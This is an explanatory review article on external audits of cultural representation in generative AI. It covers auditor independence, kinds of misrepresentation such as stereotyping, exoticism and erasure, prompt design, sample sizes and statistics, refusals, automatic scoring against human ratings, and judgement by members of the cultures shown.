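# External auditing of how generative AI systems represent cultures, and the limits of auditors' access

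## What is audited, by whom, and what counts as misrepresentation

Generative AI systems produce text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. People use them all over the world, but companies in a handful of countries build most of them. An external audit is a structured test of such a system by people outside the company that built it. Audits of cultural portrayal examine the details a system supplies when the user leaves them out, such as what an Egyptian street looks like, or a lawyer in Finland, or a person from Sudan cooking dinner.

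*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2025 test of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The researchers asked in Arabic for "a person doing sports in Egypt", using the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Before generating an image, the system rewrote the request as a short scene with a runner in light sportswear on the bank of the Nile in Cairo, and the pyramids in the background under a cloudless sky. The scene is plausible, but the original request didn't mention pyramids and could equally describe an Egyptian playing squash in a gym.

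### Who counts as an auditor

An audit compares what a product does with clearly stated expectations, standards or claims, according to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*. Financial auditors can check the books against accounting rules, but nobody has written such rules for how AI should portray a country such as Egypt. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) note that the major AI firms keep no standardised metrics for cultural competency. Auditors therefore have to set the expectations themselves, as well as design the test.

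*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of auditing in the European Union, classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, a company tests its own product. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractor working for the developer, such as a large consulting firm. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an organisation with no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues also classify audits ordered by a customer as second-party, for instance when a public agency wants a product checked for bias before buying it.

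Definitions of "external" differ, and here an external auditor is anyone outside the company, whether commissioned or independent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term only for auditors hired by the audited organisation, and call regulators, journalists and non-profits "third-party". Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also count researchers and civil society groups as external. Raji and colleagues observe that critical work by academics, journalists and non-profits is not conventionally called an audit. Most published tests of how image generators show cultures are work of this kind.

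Who pays for an audit affects what outsiders get to read. Companies rarely share the results of their internal audits, as Verma and colleagues point out, and a hired consultant's findings may reach the public only in the client's version. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks independence on a scale, from self-review at the bottom to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access. An academic with an API key fits this scale badly, because the company doesn't pay them but they have no right of access either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that covers this case. It counts evaluators as independent when they can judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the infrastructure for the test.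 The developer fills both roles when an auditor can reach the model only through the developer's own API.

The auditor must also specify whether the test covers a model or a deployed system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A deployed system is the whole product a person uses, including the model and the hidden instructions, prompt rewriting, routing and filters around it. In the Egyptian case, the pyramids were added to the text before it reached the image model. Testing the image model alone would have missed them, and looking only at the finished picture would not have shown which component added them.

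### Kinds of misrepresentation

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning studied allocational harm, the unfair denial of opportunities or resources in areas such as employment, finance and housing. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) contrasts this with representational harm, in which a system's outputs affect what people believe about a group and so the group's standing in society. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm, and that it is also damaging in its own right because stereotypes can serve to justify oppression.

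*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour from its effect in the world, and locates the harm in the effect, which is to further entrench a social hierarchy. This distinction is useful to auditors because those who examine outputs observe only the behaviour and have to infer the harm.

Cultural misrepresentation, in general, is output that portrays a culture or group falsely, narrowly or demeaningly, or leaves it out. Researchers distinguish several forms.

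The unmarked default is what a system produces when the request names no country, language or group. In one example from *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators with South Asian participants, Google's Imagen and Parti drew Western-looking churches when asked for "a photo of a house of worship".

Stereotyping reduces a group to a fixed set of widely recognised attributes. In the same study, a request for people spending their day in Peshawar, Pakistan, produced dusty streets and signs of poverty. Corvi and colleagues also count flattering stereotypes, such as the "model minority".

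A system flattens a culture when it shows it through a narrow range of features, whatever the subject of the request. Snow in one picture of Finland is unremarkable, but it is a sign of flattening when it appears in Finnish scenes about advertising, politics and family life alike. Urman and colleagues treat flattening as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping, which also requires that the features be stock attributes of the culture.

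Exoticism is the over-amplification of particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate detail. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, found images of Egyptians wearing the pharaohs' striped headcloth while cooking and on aeroplanes. In their account, exoticism is distinctive because it persists even when the prompt contradicts it. For example, images of Indigenous Americans still showed feathered headgear when the prompt asked for caps.

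*Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) traces five harms to a clash between the assumptions built into a system and the culture in which people use it. One is erasure, which leaves out or trivialises a group's people, knowledge or history. The paper's example is an image generator that draws a mosque to symbolise Islam, as if the word had no political, historical or artistic meaning. The other four are weaker performance for some cultures (a vision system that fails to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower), foreign categories imposed on local life, safety filters that miss local terms of abuse, and breaches of local norms, such as text that mixes sacred words with profane ones. Not all of these harms are misrepresentation, since a filter that misses a slur fails the people it should protect but does not portray them.

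Erasure is the hardest of these to demonstrate because auditors must show that something is missing. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) divide it into omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where only one dimension of it appears. To test for omission, they asked a language model which city to visit for a given interest, such as art, museums or spirituality. Eight of 22 world regions, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa, never appeared in the 280 answers. The model recommended Southern Asia often only when the traveller wanted spiritual experiences.

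In a test for simplification, a model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions focused most on culture were Western, and nine of the ten whose descriptions focused least on it were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than descriptions of cities on any other continent. This pattern appears only when continents are compared. Within the descriptions of African cities, the raters found culture in 21 per cent and the economy in 20 per cent.

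*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as the de-emphasis of some target in an output meant to reflect some body of knowledge. The de-emphasis is judged against an alternative output that would do less to repeat an undesirable social or historical pattern. A summary, for example, cannot erase someone's nationality if the original document never mentioned it. Anyone who alleges erasure therefore needs to specify what the system should have drawn on and what a better answer would have looked like.

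### Why there is no simple ground truth

Auditors face the same problem with every other kind of misrepresentation, because they lack a reference to judge the output against. An auditor of a medical system can often find out later whether the patient was ill, but no photograph can serve as the standard for how Egyptian sport should look.

Prabhakaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can encode a culture as a fixed variable, because cultures vary internally and keep changing. Images can also misrepresent a culture by repeating something typical of it. Ghosh and colleagues found that the image generator Stable Diffusion repeatedly showed people from Sudan in white robes and turbans. Such clothes are common in Sudan, so any single image might seem fair, but a series in which everyone wears them implies that people there dress no other way.

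Asking members of a culture does not settle what counts as misrepresentation, because they disagree. Van Liemt and colleagues, most of them at Google, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked whether any aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. In India, 39 per cent said yes and 39 per cent said no. In Italy, 41 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no, with the rest unsure. The question concerns limits on depiction in general, and people who disagree about those limits might still agree that a particular image is absurd. The results also depend on who answered. The Indian respondents took the survey in English and about 70 per cent of them were under 35, so the sample excludes much of India's population.

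Auditors have to choose a standard all the same, and the candidates conflict.

One standard is a match with population statistics. Qadri and colleagues apply it when they observe that London accounted for every Northern European recommendation and Paris for 94 per cent of the Western European ones, though each city holds less than a tenth of its region's people. The standard is easy to check where figures exist, but often they do not. Qadri and colleagues worked with cities partly because countries count ethnicity in different ways, or not at all, and no statistical office records what is in the background when Egyptians jog. Proportional sampling can also leave out small groups. If a group forms two per cent of a population and a generator samples people in exact proportion, the group will be missing from more than nine in ten batches of four single-person portraits. A perfect match can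 also repeat an injustice, as when pictures of doctors show mostly men because most doctors in some country are men.

Another standard is diversity of output, which can reverse a ranking based on share. Northern Africa appeared in under 3 per cent of the travel answers but with five different cities, while Northern Europe appeared in 28 per cent with London alone. Diverse output can still be unrepresentative. DALL-E 3 expanded the request "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern, a mix that doesn't resemble the families of any particular country.

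The remaining standard is acceptance by the people shown. Unlike the other two, it can rule out an image that is statistically ordinary but humiliating. Urman and colleagues defer to this standard on principle. They measure how unevenly systems treat different contexts and let the communities concerned decide what a good portrayal would contain. But acceptance is subject to all the disagreement just described, and the auditor still has to decide whose acceptance counts.

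The same batch of images can pass one of these standards and fail another, so a finding of "bias" means little until the auditor says which standard they applied, preferably before collecting the images.

### What the auditor can see, and the order of work

The evidence also depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

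- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more, like anyone with a ChatGPT account.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the model gives to words.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor can see material around the model, such as training data, documentation, logs and internal test results.

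How much access auditors need is disputed. The rewritten Egyptian prompt arguably gave limited grey-box access, because it was an intermediate output that OpenAI's API happened to return.

Audits follow roughly the same steps whatever access the auditors have, and the exoticism study illustrates most of them. An audit starts with a claim, in this case that image generators show people from certain countries in similar clothes regardless of what they are doing. The auditors then write prompts to test the claim. Ghosh and colleagues used one template, a person from a given country doing a given activity, and filled it with 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, plus the United States, Britain and Australia. Because a generator returns a different picture each time, they took 25 samples for each prompt.

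Software compared each image with images of a person from the same country doing nothing in particular and scored their similarity, with a score near 1 meaning that the activity changed almost nothing. The scores are meaningful when compared across countries. The three Western countries averaged 0.40 and the other thirteen 0.74, with Papua New Guinea highest at 0.88. The scores measure how similar the images are but not which features they share, so the researchers also had to look at the images to establish that the clothes had stayed the same.

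Auditors then look for a cause, but they can seldom identify it from outputs alone, because training data, prompt rewriting and filters can all have similar effects on outputs. When they publish, they should include the prompts, the dates and the version of the system, because nobody can repeat the test without them. The last step is the company's response. If the company doesn't respond, the only way to learn whether anything has changed is to send the same prompts again.

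## Prompts, samples and automatic scores

Auditors with black-box access control only what they ask, how often they ask it and how they score the answers. A poor choice in any of these can create a false appearance of bias or hide a real bias.

### Wording the prompts

The simplest prompt names no culture, so it measures the system's default. It works only if the wording leaves open whatever the auditor wants to measure. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined which social values image generators express when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Its prompts described scenes such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, which a system could draw as a formal or an informal lesson. Language models and human reviewers together rejected 180 of 2,953 scenes because their wording favoured some values over others. One rejected scene had a manager rewarding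 "excellent work performance", which favours achievement.

A model's default output doesn't show how it responds when the user asks for something else. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote each scene in *IMPLICIT-Bench* in three versions: a neutral one ("a mover helping with relocation"), one that states the stereotype (a man) and one that contradicts it (a woman). The image generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of the neutral images and its opposite in 5 per cent. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 per cent of the time and requests for its opposite only 54 per cent. Telling users to be more specific is therefore a partial remedy at best. The 52 per cent is not a rate for everyday requests, because the researchers kept only 1,831 of their 4,705 initial scenes, those in which Qwen-Image seemed to lean towards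 the stereotype.

When a prompt names a group, the auditor has to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the rest of the prompt. If the Nigerian prompts were all about cooks and the German ones all about lawyers, any difference in the outputs could come from the jobs. Auditors usually pair every group with every role to avoid this problem.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. The researchers combined 14 demographic terms (six racial or ethnic, such as "South Asian", and eight national, such as "Nigerian") with two sexes and eight jobs, and requested five images of each combination. This produced 14 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 1,120 images per system, or 30,240 in all. Further prompts left out the demographic term, the sex or the job to capture the systems' defaults, which brought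 the total to 51,300.

No prompt mentioned looks. Three programs, trained on people's judgements of real faces, then scored each generated face for attractiveness. On both main measures, 24 of the 27 systems produced faces that scored significantly higher than photographs of real people. Faces from "White" prompts outscored faces from "Nigerian" prompts in every system. The top-ranked group varied by program (one put White faces first, another Korean), but all three put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places. Jobs did not explain the gap, since the difference between White and Black faces on the primary measure was 0.60 points in high-prestige jobs and 0.63 in the others.

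Alvero and colleagues ran the same programs on photographs and found a gap of 0.23 points between White and Black people, compared with 0.61 in the generated images. The programs may have learned to score White faces higher, but a constant bias of this kind can't explain the whole gap in the generated images. The programs may also score the same glossy finish higher on some faces than on others, which this comparison doesn't rule out.

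### Languages and names as signals

An audit that changes a prompt's language and the country it names at the same time can't separate their effects. Lyu and colleagues varied them independently. They ran each scene in English with no country named and with the United States, China, Thailand and India, and in Chinese, Thai and Hindi with no country, the matching country and the United States. Switching from English to Chinese left the prevailing values unchanged in all six image systems they tested. Naming China instead of the United States had more effect, but it mostly changed how strongly an image expressed a value and seldom changed which value it expressed.

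*SoS* (2026), another study of multilingual prompts, found that the language of the prompt clearly affected the images. Trees appeared in more than 68 per cent of one generator's images from Finnish prompts, and saris in over 16 per cent of another's from Hindi prompts. The two studies' results are compatible, because a system can change the clothes and the landscape and still draw the same relaxed, informal classroom. A claim that language "makes no difference" therefore applies only to the property the auditor measured.

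Translation adds another risk. If the Hindi version of a scene is slightly more formal than the English one, the auditor will mistake the translator's choice for the system's behaviour. Lyu and colleagues told their translators to preserve each scene's content and gaps, and to make no cultural adaptations.

Auditors can also signal a group without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from American anti-discrimination law, in which unequal treatment of certain surnames or neighbourhoods can serve as evidence of racial bias when nobody can prove intent. The researchers used 50 surnames, 50 places and 50 occupations as proxies for race, and generated 100 images for each with three systems. The US Census Bureau publishes racial statistics for all three kinds of proxy, so they could compare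 each set of images with a real population.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted every image into a racial category. The researchers then computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If a city is 60 per cent Black and 40 per cent White, and the images are 20 per cent Black and 80 per cent White, both differences are 0.4 and the distance is half their sum, which is also 0.4. A value of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Because of chance, even a generator that sampled people in the proportions of the whole US population would average roughly 0.07 with 100 images.

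The average distance from the census was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three showed too few Black people. Imagen fell short of the census figure for every prompt whose real population was more than 5 per cent Black. Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Kim and Schmidt, gave close matches, but "Charles", which is common among Black Americans, did not. Stable Diffusion matched the census worst but produced the widest range of skin tones.

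The sorting step is the weak point. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 300 images by hand. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.79, and their average agreement with Gemini was 0.72. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.46, so the results for that group are unreliable. Mucher and colleagues take no position on whether generated images should match the census. They point out that only 5 per cent of American lawyers are Black, and leave it to schools and other buyers to decide whether a generator should reproduce that.

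### Open-ended stories

Most bias tests for language models are forced-choice tests, in which the model picks an answer or fills in a blank. They are easy to score, and the best models now pass them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about people from different groups. But a model that picks fair answers on these tests may still write stereotyped fiction.

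*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 language models in ten languages. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has an interest in finding that models need it. The seventh is at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The team has released its code, the stories and the ratings, so a sceptical reader can redo the analysis.

Each prompt specified one trait of a short story's main character (such as being a senior) and a scene (such as a job interview), and the model invented the rest. The 79 traits and 36 scenes produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, and about 650,000 in all. Native speakers translated the materials by hand. Three language models then labeled the character's other traits in every story, such as religion, income and profession.

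The analysis looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. Its main measure was lift, which is a trait's frequency among characters with another trait divided by its frequency among all characters. If 5 per cent of all characters worked in finance but 15 per cent of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

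Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so an English-only audit would have missed many of them. For example, the models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages that they associate with developing countries.

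A trait that more than half of all characters share can never reach the lift threshold of 2, because its frequency in any subgroup can't exceed 100 per cent. The method therefore finds traits that models give mainly to particular groups, but misses those they give to nearly everyone, including any unmarked default.

The choice of raters also affects the counts. The panel was 90 per cent White, and Le Jeune and colleagues argue that their counts are lower bounds because British raters will overlook stereotypes that are harmful only in, say, India. This is plausible, but the counts could also be too high if the panel objected to pairings that the people concerned find unremarkable.

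### When the system refuses

Auditors often drop requests that produce no output, although a refusal is itself a result and also changes the remaining sample.

In *CulturalFrames* (2025), Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues sent 983 prompts about everyday life in ten countries to four image generators. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 of them, mainly because of a policy against depicting children, while OpenAI's system blocked five. The policy removes much of family life from the test, though it doesn't single out any culture. In *CuRe* (2025), DALL-E 3 returned images for 95 per cent of the requests about architecture but only 34 per cent of those about people. The problem persists in newer systems. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21 per cent of the neutral prompts in the study by Dai and colleagues, mostly those about race, religion or profession.

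If a filter blocks the prompts that would have produced the worst images, the remaining images make the system look better than it is. Nayak and colleagues therefore compared the four generators only on prompts for which all four had produced images.

A single refusal may also be due to chance. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of photo-editing systems, repeated each request five times under identical conditions. Gemini mostly gave the same response each time, while GPT was less consistent. Requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities were refused more often than those involving Black or White ones. Urman and colleagues tried each prompt at least five times, and up to 25 times with DALL-E 3, before recording a refusal. They found that refusals were concentrated in certain topics and regions.

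Comparing refusal rates between groups requires the same care as comparing images. Mentioning a group can trigger a refusal even in a harmless request, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models. The same audit warns that raw refusal rates mislead when some groups appear more often than others in the hostile prompts. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing only the group named in the prompt. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) did so with sexualised requests and found that Meta's image generator refused less often when the subject was a Black girl than when she was White or Asian. The difference was not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small, and more images could have shown whether it was real.

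### How many images

Because outputs vary from one run to the next, any share counted from a few pictures is an estimate. Suppose 40 of 50 images of a country show some stereotyped feature. The observed share is 80 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. Its formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

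where p is the observed share (0.8), n the number of images (50) and z the constant for 95 per cent confidence (1.96). If an auditor built such intervals again and again from new samples, about 95 per cent of them would contain the true share. With only five images, the same 80 per cent would give an interval from 38 to 96 per cent, and with 500 images one from 76 to 83. The Wilson formula also behaves sensibly at the extremes. If all 50 images show the feature, the simpler textbook formula gives no margin of error at all, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93 to 100 per cent.

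A difference between two countries is harder to establish than the share for one country. If 40 of 50 images show a feature for one country and 32 of 50 show it for another, the gap is 16 percentage points. Two countries with identical true rates would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in 100, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The threshold produces more false alarms as auditors run more tests. An auditor who checks 31 contexts at the 5 per cent level should expect an average of 31 × 0.05 = 1.55 false alarms if the system treats every context alike. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80 per cent. An auditor who writes up the most striking country may therefore be reporting noise.

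The bluntest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 31 tests, each result would need a p-value below 0.0016. Alvero and colleagues used it to correct for 162 comparisons. On their two main measures, the gap between White and Black faces ran in the same direction in all 54 comparisons, and 46 remained significant after the correction. A correction this strict also misses some real differences.

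StereoTales involved far more tests and used methods that limit the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported associations. This is less strict than trying to avoid even one false alarm. A correction works only if the auditor counts every comparison they tried, including the ones they left out of the paper.

Selection can create the same problem before any formal test. Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, and some of these had inevitably done so by chance. They drew 300 of the chosen scenes at random and generated new images. The share of these scenes that leaned towards the stereotype fell from 87 per cent in the original images to 61 per cent in the new ones. Only 9 per cent of the rejected scenes leaned that way in the same check, so the bias was real, but the first measurement exaggerated it. Anyone who searches for bad prompts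 will make this mistake if they report the rate from the same images they used to choose the prompts.

### Why many images can't replace many prompts

A thousand images of a man at an Egyptian market establish very precisely what the system does with that sentence. They give no information about Egyptian offices. The uncertainty in an average has two sources, and extra images reduce only one of them. With k prompts and m images of each, the variance of the average is approximately

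B/k + W/(k × m)

where B is the variance of the true rates between prompts and W is the variance between images of the same prompt. Increasing m shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched.

Suppose that a stereotype appears in half of all images on average, that its true rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the auditor can afford 1,000 images. Dividing the images evenly among 100 prompts instead of ten reduces the margin of error from about 13 points to about 5.

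The proxy audit shows how much less precise an estimate can be for surnames in general than for the surnames tested. Flux Schnell's average distance from the census for surnames was 0.302, with a published 95 per cent interval of 0.298 to 0.311. That interval is reasonable for the 50 surnames tested, but the standard deviation across them was 0.231. If they were a random sample of American surnames, the interval for American surnames in general would be closer to 0.24 to 0.37. However, the researchers did not choose them at random, but picked names that were common in each racial group.

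The wording of a prompt can affect an audit's results even when the subject stays the same. Many audits use a bare template such as "a photo of a doctor". For 246 subjects, Dai and colleagues compared images from this kind of template with images of the same subject in a scene. The images' lean toward stereotypes differed between the two about twice as much as chance would explain. A system that passes an audit with the bare template may therefore fail when the prompt places the doctor in a scene.

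Some questions, such as whether a system flattens a culture, nevertheless require several images per prompt as well as many prompts. Nayak and colleagues generated one image per prompt from each system because a check had shown that repeats varied little. This is an efficient way to estimate an average, but as they acknowledge, raters who see a single picture can't detect a pattern across pictures, such as the recurring robes and turbans in images of Sudan.

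### Turning images into scores

Nobody can look carefully at 51,300 images, so auditors use software. Two older studies established much of the practice. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni and colleagues, generated 30 images for each of 146 prompts. *ViSAGe* (2024), by Jha and colleagues, looked for stereotypes of more than 130 nationalities. According to *GLEaN*, by Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), it found that offensive depictions were most common for people from Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. Four methods are now common. They can be compared using the example of an auditor who has 50 images of an ordinary working day in India, many of which show women in saris.

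In the first method, the auditor lists attributes that people associate with a country, such as saris, searches for each one in the images and reports how often it appears. The result is easy to understand, but the audit can find only what is on the list. SoS attributes some of the differences it found between languages to thin coverage of certain cultures in its source. Lists can also contain doubtful entries. When Dai and colleagues asked twelve people whether the associations in their benchmark were real stereotypes, 76 per cent of the answers were "yes", 7 per cent "no" and the rest "unsure". Counting also ignores context, so a sari scores the same at a wedding as on a building site.

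A second approach measures how similar images are, without using a list. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a long series of numbers that is similar for similar images. Software then computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the images are alike. The exoticism study described earlier relied on similarity scores. Mucher and colleagues used one embedding for the whole picture and another for the face. Images of Asian people from two of the three systems were more alike in overall composition than in their faces.

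Because such a score doesn't identify what the images share, 50 pictures with the same lighting and pose might be scored as "flat", and 50 pictures of saris in different colours and settings as diverse. The networks also have biases. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that CLIP, the network behind many of these scores, associates faces with warmth or competence partly according to race.

Descriptions in words are easier to interpret. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes each picture, and the auditor counts the terms. This can reveal content that nobody would have thought to list in advance. In SoS, the word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of almost a quarter of the images that one generator produced from Chinese prompts.

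A model's description of an image is limited to what the model detects and has a word for. If the model calls every Indian garment a "dress", the data will contain no record of saris. The description also won't normally mention what is absent. Some newer tools try to fill such gaps in knowledge. CAIRe, for example, matches objects in an image to entries in an outside knowledge base, according to *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026).

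The describing model may also refuse. *VISTA* (2026) found that Qwen2-VL declined to describe 51 per cent of the Asian people and 37 per cent of the White people it was shown. Four of the other five models tested refused hardly anyone, so auditors can avoid the problem by using a different model, but they have to check for refusals first.

Finally, auditors can use a vision-language model as a judge. They give it the image, the prompt and some criteria, and it returns a score or picks an option. Because the model can take the setting into account, it could in principle distinguish the wedding from the building site.

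An automatic score depends on which model is used as the judge. Dai and colleagues put the same question about the same neutral images to two models. Qwen3-VL detected the stereotype in 52 per cent of the images and GPT-5.4 in 37 per cent. The two models almost never gave opposite answers, but GPT-5.4 gave the answer "neither" more often. The choice of judge changed the headline rate by 15 percentage points but had little effect on comparisons between prompts.

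Using several AI judges doesn't remove errors they share. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. Human raters gave it 0.42 out of 5 for gender stereotyping, since it showed a woman in a setting associated with men. Two AI judges from different companies both gave it 4, apparently because they reacted to the trophies and ignored the woman.

Irrelevant details can also affect the result. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) asked two small models to choose the best of three or four candidate images for a cultural prompt. Both tended to choose images near the start of the list, and for some prompts the order alone determined whether they chose the best image or the worst. Auditors can shuffle the order and discard choices that change with it.

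A more serious problem arises when the same model helps make the images and then scores them. Dai and colleagues used Qwen3-VL both to rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes and to score the resulting images, and its scores showed a clear improvement. When a judge that had not been involved scored a subset of the images, the stereotypes were still somewhat weaker, but the combined score for fairness and accuracy no longer improved significantly.

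Judging harm is even harder. In StereoTales, the language models' average harm ratings for each association correlated at 0.62 with the British panel's. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. They also underrated harm in education, employment and income, the areas where their own stories contained the most harmful associations.

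### How far the scores agree with people

CulturalFrames is the most direct test of automatic scores on cultural images. Nayak and colleagues took statements about customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, and had a language model turn them into prompts. People from each country checked its prompts, and three people from that country rated each image, for a total of 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images.

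The raters considered explicit expectations, which the prompt states, and implicit ones, which anyone familiar with the culture would have. For "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit. In 44 per cent of the ratings, the image failed to meet explicit expectations, implicit ones or both.

The researchers then compared the human ratings with several automatic scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how well an image matched its prompt. The correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.38.

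These figures are weak evidence that the software is almost as good as a second person, because 0.38 is low to begin with and similar scores can be given for different reasons. VIEScore, an AI judge that came a close second at 0.30, also explains its scores in writing. The researchers had four language models rate how well these explanations matched the human raters' complaints, and spot-checked 100 of the results. The average rating was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the same guidelines as the human raters raised this only to 2.37.

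The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly across countries. Raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil complained mostly about things specified in the prompt, while raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about things it didn't mention, such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothes. A score that only checks an image against the words of the prompt will miss more of the second kind of problem, so it will tend to overrate the system's images of Japan and Iran. That would distort the comparison between cultures that most audits are meant to provide.

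AI judges have improved since 2025, and Dai and colleagues report correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 between two newer judges and human raters. However, their test was easier. It included images that deliberately showed a stereotype or its opposite, which are easy to rank, and it compared the judges with the average rating from twelve people, which smooths out individual disagreement. The raters were student volunteers from the researchers' own group. Only six of the images concerned nationality, too few to tell how well the judges rate such images.

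Automatic scores that correlate only moderately with human ratings can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the beauty-bias audit, 550 American adults rated a sample of the faces, and the three programs' correlations with their ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. The primary program fell just short of 0.50, the minimum the researchers had set in advance. By the programs' scores, the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's faces and photographs of real people shrank over successive versions from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36, but by the human ratings it grew from 0.97 points to 1.62 on a seven-point scale. Alvero and colleagues used the automatic scores to compare systems and groups, and relied on the human ratings for any statement about how attractive people find the faces.

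## Judgement by members of the culture shown

Some errors in a generated image are visible only to people who know the culture it shows. Software can detect a sari, but a Bangladeshi viewer may also see that its pattern is Indian. Many auditors therefore show images to members of the culture and ask them what is wrong and why. This is slow and expensive, and the auditor has to decide which members to ask.

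### What insiders notice

For image generators, the method goes back to *AI's Regimes of Representation*, a 2023 study by Rida Qadri and three colleagues at Google. They recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, including academics, museum and arts workers, and people who knew the culture simply from living in it. Each person attended two 90-minute discussions with others from the same country. Between the discussions, participants suggested subjects, which the researchers used to write 120 prompts. They ran each prompt through two of four image generators. At the second discussion, each participant judged images from four or five prompts.

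The participants objected when an image got the established details of a subject wrong, though they didn't expect a single correct picture of a subject such as a South Asian family. A request for "Heer Ranjha", a famous love story set in rural Punjab, produced a man dressed like a north Indian monarch, although Ranjha comes from a farming family, and left out Heer, the woman. Images of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the campaign for recognition of Bengali, contained Hindi text. In images of the country's liberation war, men in turbans looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. All of these images would have passed if they had been scored only on whether they looked South Asian.

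In other images, each detail was plausible, but the choice of details was a problem. Every man shown at a political protest in Pakistan wore a shalwar kameez, a long tunic with loose trousers, and nobody wore the Western clothes that are also common there. A participant from the Dalit community, which is at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, said that a request for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration. Another participant noticed that the dark, poorly defined bodies in some images resembled colonial-era photographs, which photographers lit and developed to suit white skin.

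Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues also took a community-centred approach in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024). Later researchers adopted the study's terms "exoticism", described earlier, and "cultural misappropriation", in which a system mixes features of one culture into images of another.

### The argument for thick evaluation

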